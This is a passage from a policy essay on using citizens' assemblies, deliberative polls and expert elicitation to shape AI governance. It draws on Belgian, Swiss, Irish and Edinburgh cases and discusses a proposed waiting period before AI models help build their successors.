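Proposals from ordinary citizens may also have a legitimacy with the public that lobbyists' proposals lack. An Irish assembly led to the legalisation of abortion in 2018, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). But this legitimacy is not guaranteed. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) notes that Irish voters later rejected changes recommended by another assembly, and that opponents questioned whether such assemblies were representative.

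A drawback of assemblies is the pressure to conform. Members of the Belgian assembly voted on whether to put each message in the report, and someone with doubts can say yes to that more easily than to whether the message is right. All nine messages passed almost unanimously. One man abstained on a message he agreed with because he had felt barely able to take part in the debate.

The agreed text did not always match what members thought individually. The Belgian message on work warns of rising unemployment, and another message suggests exploring a universal basic income. Yet in individual questionnaires, members' average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5 on a five-point scale. Members may have thought good policy would prevent the losses, or the text may have reflected the worries of a few. An official who read only the messages would not know that the typical member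 no longer saw AI as a threat to jobs.

Assemblies can also miss rare views. If 5% of the population holds a view, the chance that a random group includes nobody who holds it is 29% for 24 people, 13% for 40 and 5% for 60. Even when one or two members hold it, they need to persuade most of the others. An assembly therefore tends to filter out rare views, whether or not they are correct. One remedy is a minority report. The Irish jury produced one, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025).

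### Little about catastrophe

None of the three assemblies made a proposal specifically about AI causing a catastrophe. The Irish assembly could not have, because its question covered only healthcare. The Belgian panel came closer, citing nuclear weapons as a precedent for global agreements and insisting that humans remain responsible for what machines do in war. But its nine messages do not discuss the broader possibility of people losing control of AI.

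The Swiss case is more surprising, because the organisers' own survey had shown that many people were worried. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. Respondents could also pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy. 68% of them picked data protection, which made up 36.4% of all choices. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI made up 21.3% of choices, which at the same ratio means that about 40% of respondents picked it.

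That priority did not become one of the assembly's five issues, although protecting workers did, with only 9.1% of the choices. The members came closest to the subject in their preamble, where they described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

The members may have changed their minds after learning more, which assemblies are meant to allow. It is also easier to draft a proposal on retraining than one on controlling a system nobody has built yet. Or the issue may have been dropped when the members cut eight groups of concerns to five. Without a private vote on each concern at the end, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

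An assembly's setting may also affect what it recommends. The People's Panel on AI met in Britain during the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and followed the summit as part of its work. Its first recommendation was a global governing body for AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*).

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear.

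### Who accepts the invitation?

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly don't volunteer. In Belgium 7.2% did, and in Switzerland 2.5%. When Brussels invited 8,000 residents to a panel on transport, 377 (4.7%) accepted, according to Devillers, Vrydagh and colleagues. The second lottery draws only from those who volunteer.

The Swiss figures show how quotas can help correct skews in who volunteers. Of the people who answered the survey, 44% had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final members. People on the political right made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of members. The 8.1% was three people, and a fourth would have raised it to about 11%. The survey is an imperfect baseline because only a tenth of those invited replied. The EPFL AI Center thinks the technical subject may have put off people who knew little about AI.

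Quotas are less effective at making an assembly representative on traits that no census records. Bechtold and colleagues sent 14,999 invitations to Austrian assemblies on pandemic policy. Participants felt more in control of their own lives than the general population. A letter that stressed the value of different perspectives narrowed this gap and attracted more applicants than the standard letter asking for ideas.

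Concern about AI could skew an assembly in the same way. Suppose 20% of the population is very worried, and 6% of the worried accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. The worried then make up 43% of the volunteers, an amplification ratio of about 2.1. If worry is unrelated to age, gender, region and education, quotas for those traits will not change that share. The EPFL AI Center compared its volunteers' education and politics with those of other respondents, but did not report whether the volunteers were more worried about AI.

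Organisers could add a quota for attitudes. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020 by asking volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that correcting the balance of opinion can look like an attempt to rig the result. Volunteers can also lie to improve their chances of selection. For example, if few volunteers were relaxed about AI risk, an alarmed campaigner could get in more easily by claiming to be relaxed. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) tries to limit this problem with better selection algorithms.

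Organisers sometimes skew the membership on purpose. Belgium gave 38% of its seats to people aged 16 to 24, partly because many of them were about to vote in their first European election. It also sent half of its invitations to poorer people, who are less likely to accept, and paid each participant €320.

### Who chooses the speakers?

A lottery stops vocal people from joining an assembly just by volunteering, but they can still address all its members as expert speakers. The organising team normally picks the experts, and only 35% of the processes in the OECD review let members request speakers or information.

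In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organise the assembly, gave the opening presentation and spoke again the next day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and EPFL was the first institution they gave as an example.

This does not show that Salathé swayed them. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average, but that is weak evidence of balance, since people cannot easily judge which arguments a speaker left out.

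The Belgian organisers used far more experts. Their report names 35 guest speakers and advisers, mostly from universities, technology companies, hospitals and public bodies. Two worked for Microsoft, as did one of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the process. None of the employers listed specialises in catastrophic risks from AI. As a safeguard, the organisers had members raise questions first and then asked the speakers to respond. This stops experts from setting the whole agenda, though members are unlikely to ask about technical dangers they have never heard of.

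Members of both assemblies became more favourable to AI. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Neither report describes a control group, so news about AI might explain part of the change. The choice of speakers and the demonstrations of 15 AI applications that opened the Belgian panel might also have contributed. An organiser could test the speakers' effect by running two assemblies on the same question with different experts.

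Drawing speakers by lot from the respondents to a broad survey of AI researchers would make it harder to favour familiar names. Some of those drawn would be poor speakers, and a small group of speakers could still miss an important view. The organiser could make up for this by also giving assembly members the full range of survey answers.

### Edinburgh's assembly of stakeholders

An assembly can also be held without choosing its members by lottery. On 26 March 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for what it called a stakeholder assembly. According to the university's *Governing the Future* (2026), they worked at 13 tables, and the group at each table wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators sorted the cards on a wall and marked duplicates to show where agreement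 was strongest.

People who work in a system know where it fails. Participants at several tables pointed out that researchers use health service data but their findings do not always get back to doctors, a problem that few randomly chosen citizens would know about. But agreement among the tables is weak evidence of public opinion, because the participants were not a random sample. They seem to have recognised this, since people at several tables independently called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

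The university had a good deal of control over the rest. At least ten of the 13 speakers worked there. It also wrote the 16 recommendations. It says the discussions shaped them, but they are not a verbatim record. One is to provide long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. Another is to make the university the partner institution for the new citizens' assembly.

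The Swiss members also made a request that would benefit their host, but they approved the wording themselves as it appeared on a large screen. In Edinburgh, readers cannot tell from the recommendations alone which parts came from participants at the tables and which from the university, but publishing the cards would show them.

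## Which method suits which decision, and do decision makers listen?

Arguments about AI policy often mix up how likely a danger is with how much danger people will accept. For example, whether a 60-day delay is long enough depends on what people would give up for safety as well as on what the delay would prevent, even though it sounds like a technical question.

### Likely or acceptable?

Structured elicitation is for questions about what is likely. Deliberative polls and assemblies are for questions about what is acceptable.

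| | Expert elicitation | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it can answer | How likely is an outcome, and what would change the odds? | Which of these proposals would informed citizens accept? | What rules do citizens want, and why? |
| Distortion it reduces | Confident experts drowning out unsure ones | Self-selection, pressure to agree in public | Self-selection, an agenda that others wrote |
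| Distortion it leaves | Choice of experts and wording | Choice of proposals, people who decline to come | Persuasive members, loss of rare views |
| Time | About three weeks for LEAP's ninth wave | A weekend, plus recruitment | On average 3.7 days of meetings over 6.6 weeks, plus recruitment |
| Cost | About 73 hours of experts' time for 100 people at LEAP's early pace, plus staff | 16,344 recruitment interviews for Meta's 2023 forum, plus the event | €0.66 million to €2.05 million for Irish assemblies since 2016 |
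| Who can manipulate it | Whoever picks the panel or the averaging rule | Whoever writes the proposals and the briefing | Whoever picks the speakers |

The Irish costs come from the Oireachtas's *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), a written answer by the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister. The lowest figure leaves out some staff pay. The highest is for the assembly of 2016 to 2018, which considered five subjects, including abortion and climate change. That works out at about €0.4 million per subject, compared with €1.64 million for the assembly on drugs, which considered one subject.

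Estimating what is likely can't be fully separated from judging what is acceptable. Experts who estimate only the number of deaths have already made a value judgement that lost jobs and lost privacy don't count. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking citizens which outcomes matter to them before the experts start estimating.

Some decisions are also too urgent for any of these methods. A company that has to decide this week whether to shut down a misbehaving model can at most ask its own evaluators for private written judgements before they meet. And a government that doesn't yet know what the problems are would do better with an open consultation, since all three methods work best once somebody has framed a question.

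### Should AI have to wait before it helps build its successor?

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period before a much stronger model may help improve the next one. The aim is to keep AI from speeding up its own development so much that people lose control of it. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company may lengthen its wait later, and Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once.

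The gap between those numbers is a good question for experts. What would the extra 46 to 76 days prevent?

They would first need to know how much a wait slows a company down, which is less than it seems, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. A wait of *w* days then delays the next model by

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

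If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back by 10 days and a 90-day wait by 15. If it doubles the speed, the waits set research back by 30 and 45 days. The rule would therefore become stricter as AI got better at research, without anyone amending the law. METR found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, but this calculation depends on how much faster research goes with each new model than with the previous one.

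The legislature could divide the questions like this:

- **For experts:** How would waits of 0, 14, 60, 90 and 180 days change the chance of a defined disaster? How likely is it that a foreign company would take the lead? How many dangerous flaws would evaluators find in 60 days that they would miss in 14?
- **For citizens:** How large must the reduction in risk be to justify later medicines and other benefits? Who may grant exceptions? Would they prefer no wait, or a complete halt?
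- **For the legislature and its lawyers:** What counts as a breach, who enforces the rule, and what is the penalty?

Experts should also test the legal proposal's definition of a much stronger model. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the proposal as covering "significantly more capable" models. A company could avoid that rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. One solution is to compare every new model with the last one that completed the full waiting period.

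Asking about five different waits also stops the proposer from setting the starting point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a reason for AI companies to supply evidence without choosing the experts or writing the briefing, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

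A deliberative poll suits this decision better than an assembly, because the main options already exist and citizens need to choose among them. The process could take 11 weeks:

1. In weeks 1 and 2, equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the wait draft the questions. The organiser also begins recruiting 500 citizens at random and asks the first to reply which consequences matter most to them.
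2. In weeks 3 to 6, 60 experts answer privately, read one another's reasons without names, and answer again.
3. In week 7, the drafters turn the results into a briefing, and reviewers from both sides check it.
4. In weeks 8 and 9, the citizens deliberate over a weekend and answer the final survey in private. A control group answers too.
5. In weeks 10 and 11, the organiser publishes everything, and the legislature debates it and replies in writing.

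Recruitment is the most likely cause of delay, so it starts in the first week. LEAP took about three weeks to run one wave, so four weeks for two rounds is tight. Even on schedule, the whole process would take 77 days, about as long as the wait it is meant to evaluate. Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January 2027, so lawmakers who want to act before then could pass a waiting requirement that expires after six months. Opponents could fairly object that temporary rules often become permanent.

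### How to record the dissent

Suppose all 60 experts put the chance of the disaster at 4% without a wait. With a 60-day wait, 48 of them think it would fall to 3%, and the other 12 think it would rise to 6% because a less careful foreign company would take the lead. The median estimate then falls by one percentage point, but the mean falls by only 0.4 points, to 3.6%. If citizens have said they would accept the wait for a reduction of at least half a point, the law meets their condition when judged by the median but not when judged by the mean.

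Publishing only one of these averages would hide the real disagreement, which is about foreign competitors. The organiser should publish the 48–12 split with each side's reasons, and ask citizens whether they would support the wait if the 48 are right, and whether they would support it if the 12 are right. Perhaps 70% say yes to the first question and 20% to the second. Lawmakers would then have to say openly which experts they believe, and could not present that choice as the will of the people.

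### What governments did with earlier recommendations

France's citizens' convention on climate shows how much a measure of uptake depends on when it is taken. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron, who had promised to pass them on "without filter", accepted 146 of them, or 98%. But the government and parliament then weakened many of them. The convention proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train took under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account.

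Ireland has the best-known successes. Besides the assembly that led to legal abortion, a convention of two-thirds citizens and one-third politicians recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. Including politicians may have helped the proposal survive in parliament. Governments tend to convene assemblies on subjects where they are already open to change, so some of these reforms might have happened anyway.

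The two constitutional changes that voters rejected in March 2024 differed from what the assembly on gender equality had proposed. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's wording said only that the state would "strive" to support it. The defeat is therefore weak evidence that voters disagreed with the assembly.

In an exchange recorded in *Citizens’ Assembly on Education*, an Irish Taoiseach said that many assembly recommendations had become reality, but that neither government nor parliament had to accept every one. Irish governments also do not always convene the assemblies they promise. According to Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Questions 8–15* (2024), the government's programme included four, on biodiversity, Dublin's local government, drugs and education. The Taoiseach's September 2025 list of costs includes the first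 three but nothing for education.

### Has an AI forum changed a law or a product?

Taiwan's anti-fraud law is the strongest candidate for a law influenced by a public forum. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who volunteered met online to discuss how to deal with false information and fraudulent advertisements, many of them made with AI. They favoured making large platforms verify their advertisers, and the law Taiwan passed that July included such a requirement. The ministry was already working on the problem, so the forum may have shaped the law without being the reason for it.

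In one small example, public input changed an Anthropic product. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to those it used to train Claude 3. The participants voted online and did not deliberate in groups, so the example shows that a company can use public input but provides little evidence about deliberation.

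No published report on the forums run by Meta and its partners appears to trace a product change to them. Colorado's legislature weakened its AI law after the 2025 deliberative poll, but there is no evidence that the poll influenced the change. So far, the evidence that forums affect decisions is limited to one law and one principle, neither of which concerned catastrophic risk.

### Ireland's proposed assembly on AI

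An Irish parliamentary committee has asked twice for a citizens' assembly on AI. The first request was one of 85 recommendations in its interim report of December 2025, which SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) summarises. The second was in a report on 9 June 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI would affect every part of society and that earlier assemblies had created "real momentum for action", according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fine Gael is a governing party, so the demand does not come only from the opposition.

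The government does not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected the idea of an assembly. A week after the second report, members of parliament questioned the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, about the national AI strategy. Martin had proposed a forum of government, trade unions and employers on AI at work, but nobody in the exchange mentioned the assembly (Oireachtas, 2026). In October Martin planned a cabinet committee on AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact*, 2026), and he announced a new forum on workplace effects (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly in November (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

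A forum of unions and employers is quick to set up, and its members know workplaces and can carry out what they agree. But its members represent organisations, so it leaves out most pensioners, students and people without a union. Its subject is also narrower than the assembly's would be.

Martin told parliament that the debate sometimes focused too much on AI's challenges and too little on its opportunities. This is a version of the complaint that alarmed voices get too much weight, and an assembly would be one way to test it. If members heard both sides and still worried mainly about the challenges, the debate's focus would be consistent with informed opinion.

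### Can AI make deliberation faster?

AI can read faster than people. Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies* identifies eleven possible uses for AI over the life of an assembly, and concludes that they could improve assemblies if organisers proceed cautiously.

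AI can also help groups write a text they agree on. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants wrote their opinions, a language model drafted a group statement, and the model revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This is good evidence that a model can draft acceptable compromises, though a statement everyone can accept may leave out the objection that mattered most to one person.

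Weinberg raises the same concern about summaries. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a model may fold them into a general category such as "community impact". Summaries also tend to make people sound more united than they were, and participants cannot easily check them. The Canadian consultation, whose official summaries missed much of the criticism, suggests that this happens in practice. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the software classified their input, letting them flag errors, and rejecting any tool that loses rare views more often than human summarisers do.

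Using AI models to summarise citizens' statements poses a further problem when the subject is AI itself. If citizens were debating the waiting period, a model from Anthropic or OpenAI might have to summarise arguments for restricting the company that made it. An organiser could use models from two developers and have staff compare both summaries with a random sample of the original statements.

The time AI can save is also limited. Ireland's assembly on drugs finished its meetings in October 2023 and delivered its report in December. The report was published on 25 January 2024, and in mid-February parliament had still not referred it to a committee. Software might have shortened the writing, but it could not have made parliament act sooner. Participants also need time to hear an unfamiliar argument and change their minds, and software cannot do that for them.

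### Cheaper repairs

Most decisions about AI will never get an assembly or a poll, but governments and companies can improve the channels they already use.

Committees could publish whom they invited, who suggested each witness and who declined. Witness lists show only who came, so outsiders cannot tell whether a hearing was one-sided because of the chair's choices or because people declined. Publishing the names after the hearing would avoid putting pressure on people while they decide whether to testify.

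Officials could also question a sample of the people who did not respond, as the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed for postal surveys in 1946. In the imaginary consultation at the start, 76 of 1,000 experts replied, and each extreme supplied 26% of the replies although it made up 5% of the experts. Suppose officials pick 100 of the 924 who did not reply, and find three at each extreme and 94 in the middle. That suggests about 28 of the 924 are at each extreme. Adding the 20 who had already replied gives an estimate of 48 experts at each extreme, or 4.8%, close to the true 5%.

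This method works only if nearly everyone in the sample answers, so officials should keep the survey short and pay people for their time. It would be especially useful inside AI companies, which could put an anonymous question to 100 employees who did not sign the July letter.

A safety committee could take an anonymous vote before its members discuss a release, and another afterwards. If seven of ten oppose release in the first vote and only two do in the second, the board should ask what changed their minds. It may have been a good argument or the chief executive's opinion. In a committee of three or four, people can often guess who voted which way, so anonymity offers less protection.

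Finally, panels and committees could let members who disagree publish a short opinion. The Bank of England already publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. The dissenting members should state how many of them support the opinion and what result would change their minds, so that anyone can later check whether they were right.
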